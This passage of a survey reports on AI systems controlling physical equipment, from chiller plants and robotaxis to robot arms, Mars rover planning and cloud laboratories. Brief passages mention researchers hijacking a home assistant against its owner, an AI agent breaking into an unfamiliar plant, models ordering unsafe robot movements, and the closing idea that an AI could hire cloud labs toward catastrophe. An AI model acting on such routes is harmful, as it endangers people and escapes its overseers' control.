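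The paper also describes how much preparation the software needed. The engineers had no accurate simulator, so they started with less than a year of records from each building, produced under fixed rules that did much the same thing every day. Networks trained on these records could predict energy use quite well while almost ignoring the settings, which made them useless for choosing settings. To catch this, the engineers had to write tests based on their knowledge of chillers. Temperature sensors drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated them. The facility managers could recognise a bad situation when they saw it but had never had to express every limit mathematically, and some of the limits they gave combined to rule out every possible action. The engineers did not let the software choose the order in which the chillers took turns, which could change only every few weeks.

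An AI agent that broke into an unfamiliar plant would have none of this help. A more capable model might need less of it, and the models of 2026 start with far more information about chillers than a network that starts from random numbers. But the trial didn't test whether a more capable model would need less help, because its software could only run the one kind of equipment it was built for.

Researchers disagree about whether the data-centre system is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts the two building trials as reinforcement learning but doesn't count Google's data centres as confirmed, because the controller may only have made predictions and chosen the best one. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) calls the system reinforcement learning, and Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as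 similar to the earlier one. The distinction matters to people comparing algorithms but makes little difference here, since the software changed the temperature of real water either way.

The same review describes learning agents that took over the heating and cooling of a 15,000-square-metre commercial building in northern Europe in 2020, after training on a digital copy of it. In Canada, the telecoms company TELUS and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre, launched a system that manages the cooling of rooms that house network equipment. Cooling accounts for about 40% of the energy used at those sites.

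### A distillation column in Japan

Control errors can do more harm in a chemical plant than in air conditioning, and the best-known chemical plant trial gave AI control of just one distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial controls, and the chemical company JSR let a learning controller run the column for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, according to Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant*. Yokogawa had developed the algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

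Most of a chemical plant already runs on automatic control loops, but Yokogawa (2022) explained that ordinary controllers couldn't handle this job and that staff had been adjusting the valves by hand, using their own judgement. The AI took over this task, which had needed an experienced person but was only one part of that person's work.

JSR's elastomers business later became ENEOS Materials, which kept the controller. The controller had run the column for almost a year before ENEOS Materials formally adopted it, according to Oil Review Middle East's *ENEOS Materials chemical plant adopts Yokogawa’s Autonomous Control AI*. Yokogawa (2023) announced the adoption in March 2023 and called it the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Yokogawa has since described the project in *"A world's first" is now routine*.

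Yokogawa also reported that batches stopped failing to meet the specification and that maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. The 40% doesn't apply to the whole plant's steam use. The length of the run is more impressive than the steam saving. Conditions might stay easy for 35 days, but over most of a year the controller worked through changes of season, and the plant's owner was willing to keep paying for it.

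### Grids, batteries and language models

A grid battery is among the simplest equipment to control. It can charge, discharge or wait, within limits on how much energy it holds and how quickly it can move it. Deciding when to do each is harder because it depends on forecasts of electricity prices and demand. By 2020, Tesla's Autobidder software was already handling trading and dispatch for the large Hornsdale battery in South Australia. A bad forecast loses money, but the battery's own electronics still prevent overcharging.

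Grid operators have been more careful with language models. In July 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that California's grid operator planned to try generative AI on reports of power-plant and line outages, which engineers had been reading and sorting by hand. The software would analyse the reports but could not open a breaker. In factories, Siemens sells an assistant that drafts code for plant controllers (PLCs), and Thyssenkrupp's automation business planned to introduce it worldwide from 2025. An engineer still has to accept and load the code. If the engineer misses a mistake, the controller could run the faulty code for years without the language model being involved again.

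Suppliers are also building AI into equipment. CISA and its partner agencies mention models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. They expect more devices that can modify their own controls, and warn that some products with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work. An owner who replaces an old machine could therefore add both an AI controller and a new way for attackers to get in.

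### What the security agencies recommend

This is one of the worries behind the guidance on AI in operational technology that the US National Security Agency, CISA and the other agencies announced on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025). The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. Under the second principle, the agencies tell owners to check first whether an established tool would do the job, because AI adds complexity and gives attackers more to target.

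Several of the failures that worry CISA and its partners need no attacker. A model may lose accuracy, act on bad readings, or raise so many false alarms that operators get distracted and make mistakes. Language models can also invent plausible readings or facts. When something goes wrong, staff may be unable to work out why the model acted as it did, which delays the repair. The agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

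They advise testing the AI on dedicated test equipment first and moving to the working plant only after that has gone well. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation. They should log the AI's actions under its own identity, so that investigators can tell them apart from those of staff and other machines. Contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

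The agencies want a person in the loop when AI changes controls directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices. Google's cooling system follows some of their advice very well: it has local checks and an automatic fallback, and operators can take over at any time. But nobody approves each command, and the commands come into the plant from the cloud, whereas the agencies prefer data to flow out without a permanent way back in. Approving commands every five minutes would be tedious, which was the complaint that led Google to adopt direct control. Other owners will face the same pressure to skip approval, and most will have fewer engineers than Google to build the safeguards that replace the person.

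An owner's permission can also be turned against the owner: in 2025 researchers made a home assistant operate household devices against its owner's wishes.

### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the largest public example of AI controlling machines among people who haven't agreed to take part. A car has only a few important actuators (steering, brakes and motor), but streets are much less orderly than a chiller plant.

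Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before. In February 2026 it reported over 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas (Waymo, 2026). By October it was operating in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). It had about 4,000 cars and reportedly wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Waymo's published ride count has hardly changed since it reached 500,000 a week in March 2026, but its cars are driving more miles. FutureSearch puts the total at 6 million driverless miles a week by 24 November, up from about 3.9 million in the second quarter.

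The Apollo Go service run by China's Baidu had reached 30 cities by October 2026, including some where its cars are still being tested, such as London and Hong Kong. *百度Q3财报* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on Baidu's results, gives about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) for the third quarter and more than 390 million kilometres in total. The quarterly distance is less than Waymo drove in California alone.

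California requires Waymo to file data with a state regulator, and these filings are the best source on how independently the cars operate. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the filings for July to September 2026. The cars completed 4.08 million rides, 1,528,823 of them in September. They stopped 161,824 times for help from Waymo's remote staff, or about four times per 100 rides and roughly once every 200 miles. At that rate one person can look after many cars, but the California fleet still needs human help more than 1,700 times a day.

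Waymo reported 201 collisions in those months, down from 291 in the previous three, although its cars drove 18% further. That is 6 per million miles, and the regulator counts even slight contact. So the cars are reliable by ordinary standards for machines. But they keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for, as The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports, and they meet more of these as Waymo expands to more cities. Earlier in 2026, Waymo took its cars off motorways for more than two months, then gradually let them back from the end of July.

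Waymo's cars had no passenger aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California, and Hubbard notes that requests for help rise with miles driven, whether or not they are paid for. Alphabet's division for newer businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Other businesses contributed to that loss, so it doesn't show what a Waymo ride costs, but it suggests that investors are still paying for part of the service and that fares alone may not be able to fund the fleet's growth for some time.

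Even so, driverless taxis are much stronger evidence than the cooling trials of what AI can do. The software handles strangers, roadworks and weather for millions of miles a week, with feedback several times a second and only occasional help from a person. Reaching this level took years of practice, in cars fitted with sensors for the purpose and in areas that the company chose and regulators approved. Waymo said in September 2026 that its cars had driven 270 million miles autonomously. That practice would not help the software run a waterworks or carry a passenger's suitcase to the door.

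### Drones in war

In the war in Ukraine, a pilot usually steers an attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera, and both sides jam the signals. Developers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the drone over the last part of the flight, when the connection is most likely to fail.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%. This is a wartime estimate, not the result of a controlled trial, but even a much smaller gain would explain why armies want the software.

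On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from lorries parked nearby. President Zelensky said there were as many operators as drones. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route. A few minutes of software control over a cheap drone was enough to do great damage, but people had spent more than a year choosing the targets and getting the lorries into place.

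## Experiments in which AI models direct rovers and robot arms

People have long done skilled work through machines located elsewhere, and piloted attack drones are a recent example. In the late 1940s, Raymond Goertz's group at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, built mechanical arms for hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The operator stood outside, looked in through a thick window and moved a pair of handles, and linkages made the tongs inside copy each movement. The linkages also carried forces back, so the operator could feel when the tongs touched something. Later versions replaced the linkages with electric motors and cables, which let the operator work farther away.

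In 1966 the US Navy used CURV, an underwater vehicle that operators steered through a cable, to recover a hydrogen bomb from more than 750 metres of water off the Spanish coast. In 2001 surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg using remotely controlled robot arms, with a delay of about 0.15 seconds.

In all these cases, a skilled person directed the machine. Researchers have now used AI models in that role, with machines ranging from a rover on Mars to a tabletop robot arm.

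### Two drives on Mars

A surgeon can tolerate a delay of 0.15 seconds, but the people who plan a rover's drive learn how it went only afterwards. A mistake can strand a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in a sand trap in 2009. Human planners have therefore drawn rover routes by hand for 28 years, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Claude to plan the routes for Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025. According to Anthropic, they first gave it data and lessons from years of driving rovers. Claude also received high-resolution images from orbit and slope data from elevation maps. It identified hazards such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, then joined ten-metre segments into a path that avoided them. After criticising and revising the route, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language,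 which NASA originally developed for an earlier pair of rovers.

The engineers ran these commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables before sending anything to Mars. They made only minor changes to the route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level photographs showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers split the route more precisely there. Claude hadn't seen those photographs, although NASA JPL says it used the same data as human planners. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours.

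People and the rover's software made some of the decisions. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the beginning of the 10 December drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. It also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas in which the rover's self-driving software, AutoNav, may choose a path. AutoNav steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it needs a route from Earth because it is limited to what the rover's cameras can see and can't plan far ahead.

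According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, the engineers estimate that using it will halve their planning time. The two drives show that a general-purpose model can plan a usable route over unfamiliar ground when experts prepare the data and check the result, but not how often it would get a rover stuck without those checks.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested what Claude could do for people who, unlike JPL's rover engineers, had little experience with robots. In August 2025 the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers into two teams of four, one with access to Claude and one with only the internet. Each team had a day to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with a program of their own, and finally without anyone steering.

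The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks both teams completed, Claude's team took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. There were several ways to do this, and incorrect advice online led the team without Claude to give up on the easiest one. The organisers eventually gave that team a hint.

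After getting a video connection, the team without Claude wrote its control program faster than the team with Claude. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. It also told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot before it hit anyone.

The experiment involved only two teams and one day, so the exact ratio means little. All the participants also used Claude daily at work, so the team working without it may have struggled more than people who don't use AI would have.

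In a follow-up, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, removed the human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt and approved commands, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the rest. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the times were:

| Who did the tasks | Time |
|---|---|
| Team without Claude, 2025 | 361 minutes |
| Team with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
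| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

The cooling trials did not show whether a more capable model would need less preparation for an unfamiliar machine. In this experiment, such a model needed very little preparation to connect to an unfamiliar robot and get it moving. However, the robot was a commercial product with documentation online, and the researcher had plugged it in, so the model didn't have to break into anything.

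Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People steering the robot by hand had managed this by watching where the ball rolled and adjusting the next nudge. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the robot was capable of the task.

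### Slow planning and fast motor control

Nudging a ball takes a quick series of small corrections, and large language models respond slowly. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Claude plays robotics* that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Even without reasoning first, current models take 2.5 to 5 seconds per command, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

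Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands so that slow answers wouldn't count against the models, but most of the direct control was still poor. Even with a simulated arm that was fixed to a kitchen floor and couldn't fall over, the best model completed 5.5% of tasks such as putting a plate on the stove, and several models completed none.

Most robot builders split the work between a slow planner and a fast controller. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, a system that Google researchers released in 2022. Its language model broke a request such as cleaning up a spill into steps ("obtain a rag"), and other software moved the robot. Moving the robot proved harder than planning. In 2023 Google trained a language model with vision on 130,000 robot demonstrations to turn a camera image and an instruction into positions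 for the gripper. Roboticists call this a vision-language-action model. The largest version needed four AI chips and could give only one to three commands a second.

By April 2026 the layers had become more elaborate. The company Physical Intelligence built a model called π0.7, which Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe in detail. On most of its robots it works like this:

| Layer | What it produces | How often |
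|---|---|---|
| Language planner, or a person | The next step in words, such as "open the fridge door" | When the previous step is done |
| Image generator | Pictures of how the scene should look shortly | At each new step, or after 4 seconds |
| Action model | 50 small movements, enough for one second | Every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds |
| Simple controller | Signals that move the joints to each position | 50 positions a second |

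The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 of the 50 movements in each set before it switches to a new set based on fresh camera images. The spare movements keep it going while the model computes. During training, the developers simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds so that the model learned to join each new set smoothly to the old one. A planner that takes several seconds to choose the next step does little harm, because the lower layers keep correcting the movement in the meantime.

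One layer can also interfere with another. When Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a vision-language-action model, the combinations succeeded far more often than the language models alone. But on familiar tasks, every combination did worse than the action model alone, because the supervisors kept overriding good movements. Some of the stronger supervisors helped on three new tasks that the action model had always failed.

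### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Robots that work well on practised tasks are no longer rare. The AI model π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks it was trained on, such as making espresso, folding laundry and peeling vegetables. It succeeds about 60 to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks, or on familiar tasks with a robot that has never done them.

The most impressive of these involved folding a shirt with a pair of large, heavy industrial arms. Physical Intelligence had no folding data from these arms and had collected its data for the task mainly on much smaller, lighter ones. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who averaged 375 hours of remote control but had also never folded a shirt with the industrial arms, succeeded in 80.6%. The model also changed its technique to suit the machine. Human operators using the small arms often approached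 the cloth at an angle, but π0.7 gripped it from directly above with the large ones.

All the robots in these experiments had grippers with two parallel jaws. The experiments support Binder's view of crude hands better than the split hook did, because an AI controlled the robots. There is still plenty of manual work that two jaws can't do.

π0.7 needs more help with longer unfamiliar jobs. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, since the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes, but it could when a person talked it through each step. Physical Intelligence then trained the language planner on those spoken steps, and the robot did about as well without the person. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that "unfamiliar" is hard to define, because a large collection of training data may contain similar examples that nobody remembers including.

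Surgery is a hard test of the same layered design. In July 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders without human help, succeeding in all eight trials. One model chose each step and described it in words, and another moved the instruments. The organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and eight trials are too few to measure how often a rare, serious mistake would happen.

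The company Generalist has concentrated on collecting more data. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese technology article, reports that Generalist's training data had passed half a million hours by April 2026, when a new model raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%. With the next version, released in August, a person demonstrates a task once with a pair of hand-held grippers, taking 3 to 12 seconds, and the robot then attempts it with the objects in different places. A demonstration that short couldn't teach a robot to grasp, and Generalist compares it to reminding the model of something it can almost do already.

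A company that owns robots no longer has to develop motor control itself. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload data from their machines, adapt a model to those machines and run it over the internet. Customers still have to supply examples of the job.

### A general-purpose model at the controls

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as a general model for coding, office work and other computer tasks. Researchers soon found that it could also control robot arms directly, without a trained action model. It chose each position of the gripper, and ordinary geometry software calculated the joint angles needed to reach it.

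In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on each of 42 simulated tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, while the best of the 40 robot models on the public ranking averaged 19.3%. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9% with the same set-up. The comparison with the robot models isn't perfectly fair, since Astra also received a written description of each task and how it was scored.

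Astra's success rate varied widely from task to task. On a task called "solve equation" it succeeded 40% of the time, while none of the robot models succeeded at all. In a mahjong task it could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's, but it failed to complete the task in all 50 attempts, while the best robot model completed it 90% of the time. On the group of tasks that required precision, Astra succeeded in 4% of attempts. It apparently understood what to do far better than it could do it. When Zhang and colleagues gave Astra an example of a successful run in pictures and positions, its success rate on a matched set of attempts fell from 22.9% to 17.9%.

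Astra could, however, adjust to some odd conditions. Zhang and colleagues retested it on eight pick-up tasks it had already solved. It still solved all eight with the camera images upside down, and four with its directions of movement reversed. In one of those four, it noted that it had been judging forwards and backwards the wrong way round.

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of nine general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same real two-armed robot. The six tasks included stacking bowls, capping a pen and putting objects in a safe. Each model had 20 attempts at each task and up to 40 actions per attempt. Software limited how far an arm could move at once, to protect people and equipment.

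Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 48.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost the same. These scores include partial credit (putting one of three objects in the safe earns 25%), so they don't mean that the robot finished nearly half its tasks. The models usually failed because they ran out of actions or made a mistake they couldn't undo, such as knocking something off the table. They seldom got stuck.

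Any judgement about what general models can do with a robot arm may be out of date within months. The best scores were doubling about every 54 days between July and October 2026. The best speed also rose 4.4-fold, and the lowest cost per completed step fell from $2.36 to $0.38. However, the trend in scores covers only four months, and scores can't exceed 100%, which leaves room for little more than one further doubling.

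Williams found that researchers disagree about the future of this approach. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thinks one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on the robot, which would need a smaller onboard model in case the internet connection failed.

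### Delay, depth and touch

Astra's fastest configuration completed one step every 1.1 minutes on Leet and colleagues' robot, at $4.51 per step. Gemini 4 Argon, the most successful model, completed only about seven steps an hour. It sometimes took so long to work out its next step with an arm stretched out that the arm overheated from holding itself up, which ended the attempt. Delays can also make a task impossible when the object is moving. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Astra reached for an object on a conveyor belt and missed.

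Models also misjudge where things are. Berman and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 steer a real robot dog around an office, with a crosshair drawn on the dog's camera view. The model identified a small rubbish bin but treated it as safely to the left because it appeared left of the crosshair, and the dog walked straight into it. The dog got a leg caught and dragged the bin for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and drove the dog at the door until somebody stopped it. No model completed a loop of the office corridors.

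Coloured depth maps did little to improve the models' control of the simulated kitchen arm, perhaps because the models had to work out what the colour at each point meant. A movable cursor that reported the object and distance at a single point helped much more, raising the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. This suggests that some of the models' apparent clumsiness is due to missing information, which a cheap sensor or a better interface can supply.

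In Leet and colleagues' tests, the lack of touch made bowls hard to handle. The bowls were too wide to grip whole, so the robot had to pinch one side. The gripper reported only how far it had closed, and the side was so thin that the reading was the same whether or not it held the bowl. Weaker models often let go of a bowl they were already holding and tried again. Stronger ones lifted the gripper to check whether the bowl rose with it, and they completed the task in at least 70% of attempts, compared with 25% or less for the weaker ones. A person would have felt the bowl at once, as Goertz's operators could through their linkages. In another task, a model squeezed the curved lid of a pen and shot it out of reach.

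In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that Astra could use depth measurements and touch readings to correct its movements when it had them. But it still succeeded only 11.1% of the time in simulated tasks that required the gripper to reach an exact position and angle. Their tests suggest that Astra is poor at predicting the physical consequences of a movement, such as whether the arm can reach the next position from its current one.

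### Demonstrations and independent tests

Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI employee, gave Astra a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The fifth attempt was very good, according to Williams. Generalist showed its robot sweeping blocks into a bowl with a brush. When someone replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept the blocks with that instead. Li reports that nobody had taught it to do this.

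A film of one success proves that a task is possible, but viewers can't tell from it how often the robot fails, because the maker decides which attempts to publish. They also can't tell how the robot would do on tasks the maker left out, and they may not know whether someone tidied the table between attempts. Simonian at least showed all five paintings. Physical Intelligence's published success rates are more informative than a film, but the company chose the tasks, built the robots and did the scoring.

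The choice of tasks and conditions can change the result enormously, even when the tester isn't the maker. Leet and colleagues also describe a study by Jia and colleagues, who let Astra write its own control programs and gave it plenty of time. Some attempts took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. These are four results for the same model:

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
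| Jia and colleagues: five tasks in eight versions | Real arms | At least 80% in seven versions |
| Zhou and colleagues: simple and constrained tasks | Real robot | 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues: 42 standard tasks | Simulation | 22.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues: exact positions and angles | Simulation | 11.1% |

A controller's ability depends heavily on the machine, the task and the software that connects them, so none of these figures is Astra's true success rate. Researchers also keep changing that software. *JustRUA* (2026), a later study of GPT-6 models, mentions a system in which AI agents write and improve their own robot tools.

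A shared set of tests makes comparisons fairer. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced the 42 simulated tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, and a non-profit foundation maintains the public ranking. It adds 18 real-world tasks with standard equipment, lighting and starting positions, because a simulation can't fully reproduce contact between objects, motor errors or sensor noise. Zhang and colleagues also tried to run Astra on real arms, but stopped after 33 recorded attempts because it kept ordering unsafe movements. Some of these movements damaged the equipment, but nobody was hurt.

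## Experiments in automated laboratories and made-to-order production

An AI system can send a file to a company whose machines will do the work, instead of moving a robot arm itself. Workshops and laboratories have taken orders from human customers this way for years.

A customer who owns no tools can order an accurate aluminium bracket, for example, by uploading a three-dimensional drawing to a machine shop's website. Software works out a price and flags anything the machines can't make, such as a wall that is too thin. A computer-controlled cutter then carves the bracket out of a block of metal, or a 3D printer builds it up in layers. People still load the metal, measure the finished part and pack it. Circuit-board makers work from files that show where the copper tracks and holes go, and many also solder on the components.

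*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a review of the field, uses "cloud laboratory" to mean a remotely controlled laboratory that carries out experiments from code its subscribers submit. Robots do most of the work, such as mixing and measuring, and technicians do the steps that are too hard to automate. Only a few companies sell this service, and a new customer usually has to discuss the work with the company's staff and adapt it to the company's software. Ireland (2022), in *Cloud labs and remote research aren't the future of science*, wrote that in theory anyone with a laptop and a credit card could "pay and play".

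### A caffeine test, from order to result

Suppose a customer wants to test a sample for caffeine. The usual method is high-performance liquid chromatography, which pushes a liquid through a packed tube so that its ingredients come out at different times. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, set out the stages of a cloud-laboratory order. For the caffeine test they would look like this:

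| Stage | What happens | Where a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The customer gives personal details, an employer or university, and a means of payment | Staff can confirm who the customer is and ask about the work |
| Design | The customer plans the test in the laboratory's software, which turns it into machine instructions | Staff can review the plan |
| Materials | The customer posts a sample or picks one from the laboratory's stock | Staff receive and load the sample |
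| Run | The instrument separates the sample and records what comes out | The customer can often watch the data and adjust the test |
| Delivery | The customer downloads a report; some orders also include a physical product | The customer decides whether the result makes sense |

After the first two stages, staff have little chance to ask what the order is for. A technician loading a vial may notice a cracked cap, but can't tell from the vial why someone wants its contents tested.

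### Coscientist

An AI system called Coscientist wrote the code for almost exactly this test. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which was built around OpenAI's GPT-4. The model could search the web, run calculations, consult equipment manuals and start an experiment.

Emerald Cloud Lab, a company in California, has its own programming language, which was unfamiliar to GPT-4. Coscientist found the right function in the documentation and wrote code that ran successfully at Emerald on a caffeine sample. Emerald's software chose the remaining settings. The instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample, which Boiko and colleagues took as a sign that cloud laboratories need better automatic quality checks.

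In one test, Coscientist used a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of liquid between containers, to carry out two common reactions that join carbon compounds. It looked up the reactions, chose the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The program contained a wrong command for a heating module that had been released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected the command, and both reactions produced the intended compounds.

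People moved the sample plates by hand but made none of the decisions, although they had already chosen well-known reactions and stocked the robot with suitable ingredients. Emerald was also a willing host, since one of the paper's authors worked there.

### GPT-5 and protein production

A much larger project connected GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, to the cloud laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes how they made a protein more cheaply with this system. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, in which an extract of broken-up bacteria builds a protein from the DNA that encodes it, without any living cells. The mixture also needs salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients that affect one another, so the best recipe is hard to work out in advance. The protein glows green,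 which makes its yield easy to measure.

GPT-5 chose 78 recipes for each plate of 384 wells, and the laboratory tested each recipe four times. Software rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Robots mixed the liquids, kept them warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. GPT-5 then analysed the results, wrote notes on them and designed the next round. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes Ginkgo's robots as one-armed machines in glass cases that look nothing like humans. A track connects them.

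This work avoids most of the problems that general-purpose models had with robot arms. A model can take several minutes to answer while barely delaying an experiment that lasts a day, and it never has to judge how far away an object is.

Over six rounds and six months, GPT-5 designed 480 plates containing 29,527 different recipes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that the whole project tested more than 36,000 recipes on over 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for 40% less than the previous benchmark, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

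The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields:

| Recipe | Cost per litre | Protein per litre | Cost per gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford benchmark | $1,676 | 2.4 g | $698 |
| Best recipe from the GPT-5 project | About $1,283 | 3.04 g | $422 |

GPT-5 was responsible for only part of the saving. Bacterial extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost, and Ginkgo's standard procedure used less of both in every well, so most of the drop in cost per litre must have come from amounts that GPT-5 wasn't varying. Its main contribution was to find combinations of cheaper ingredients that gave more protein from less extract. Ginkgo's staff helped with this by improving the extract and changing the DNA design after the third round. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the Stanford paper, though it had suggested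 several of the ingredients behind Stanford's savings before it saw that paper.

Staff prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also wrote all the programs that ran the equipment and bought the extra ingredients GPT-5 requested when they could find them. In its notes from the first round, GPT-5 reported that identical mixtures were giving very different yields. Staff tested the liquids by hand, then diluted some and changed others so that the robots could dispense them accurately. The record comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, where the reactions get more oxygen than in the plates.

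Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had basic design errors. In one, GPT-5 divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting units, so the wells received only two sugars from the ingredients it could choose and made no protein. The recipes may not work as well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues tried one recipe on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed clear amounts of only six.

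### Furnaces, leaks and false leads

GPT-5 designed the recipes but not the programs that ran the machines. In a Google project published in August 2026, a Gemini model did both, as Coscientist had in 2023. The researchers told it what equipment and chemicals they had for growing very thin crystals in a home-built furnace. According to the Chinese technology article *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (新浪网, 2026), the model chose the temperatures and gas flows and wrote the code to run the furnace. It grew three semiconductor materials at the first attempt, including two the researchers had never grown on that machine.

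Another material was much harder to make. The model proposed 272 candidate recipes, and the researchers needed 25 rounds of experiments to get a promising crystal. When they tried to repeat it, only 11.5% of runs worked. The main problem was air leaking into the furnace, not the recipe. After people cleaned the tube, replaced the seals and improved maintenance, 68% of runs worked.

In August 2026 Anthropic opened a trial of a shared standard for connecting AI agents to laboratory and factory equipment, a job that normally takes weeks or months. The team at the quantum-computing company QuEra, an early user, found that Claude couldn't diagnose physical faults, according to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*. Claude also stopped to ask permission so often that some experiments sat paused all night, though the team preferred this to an agent that wasn't cautious enough.

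AI systems are getting better at simple laboratory handling. In *WetRobo* (2026), an AI agent that wrote its own robot programs lifted bottle caps in two laboratories, while a robot model trained on demonstrations from the first laboratory failed in the second. Larger automated laboratories now also run long experiments. 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments.

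A machine can carry out every step correctly and still give a misleading result. In a protein experiment, Google's automated biology laboratory appeared to have found better molecules, but a control test showed that the molecules didn't recognise their target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. 张 (2026), in *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, a Chinese newspaper report, adds that researchers still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot. Human scientists make such mistakes too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that the team behind A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory, had to correct its claims about how new its materials were and how well the syntheses had worked.

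### What hired machines add to arguments about catastrophe

An AI system that can pay for laboratory work can have precise physical work done without owning a robot or winning anyone's loyalty. This matters most for the claim that a few assistants with a laboratory would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because a cloud laboratory could replace some of the assistants' equipment and manual skill.

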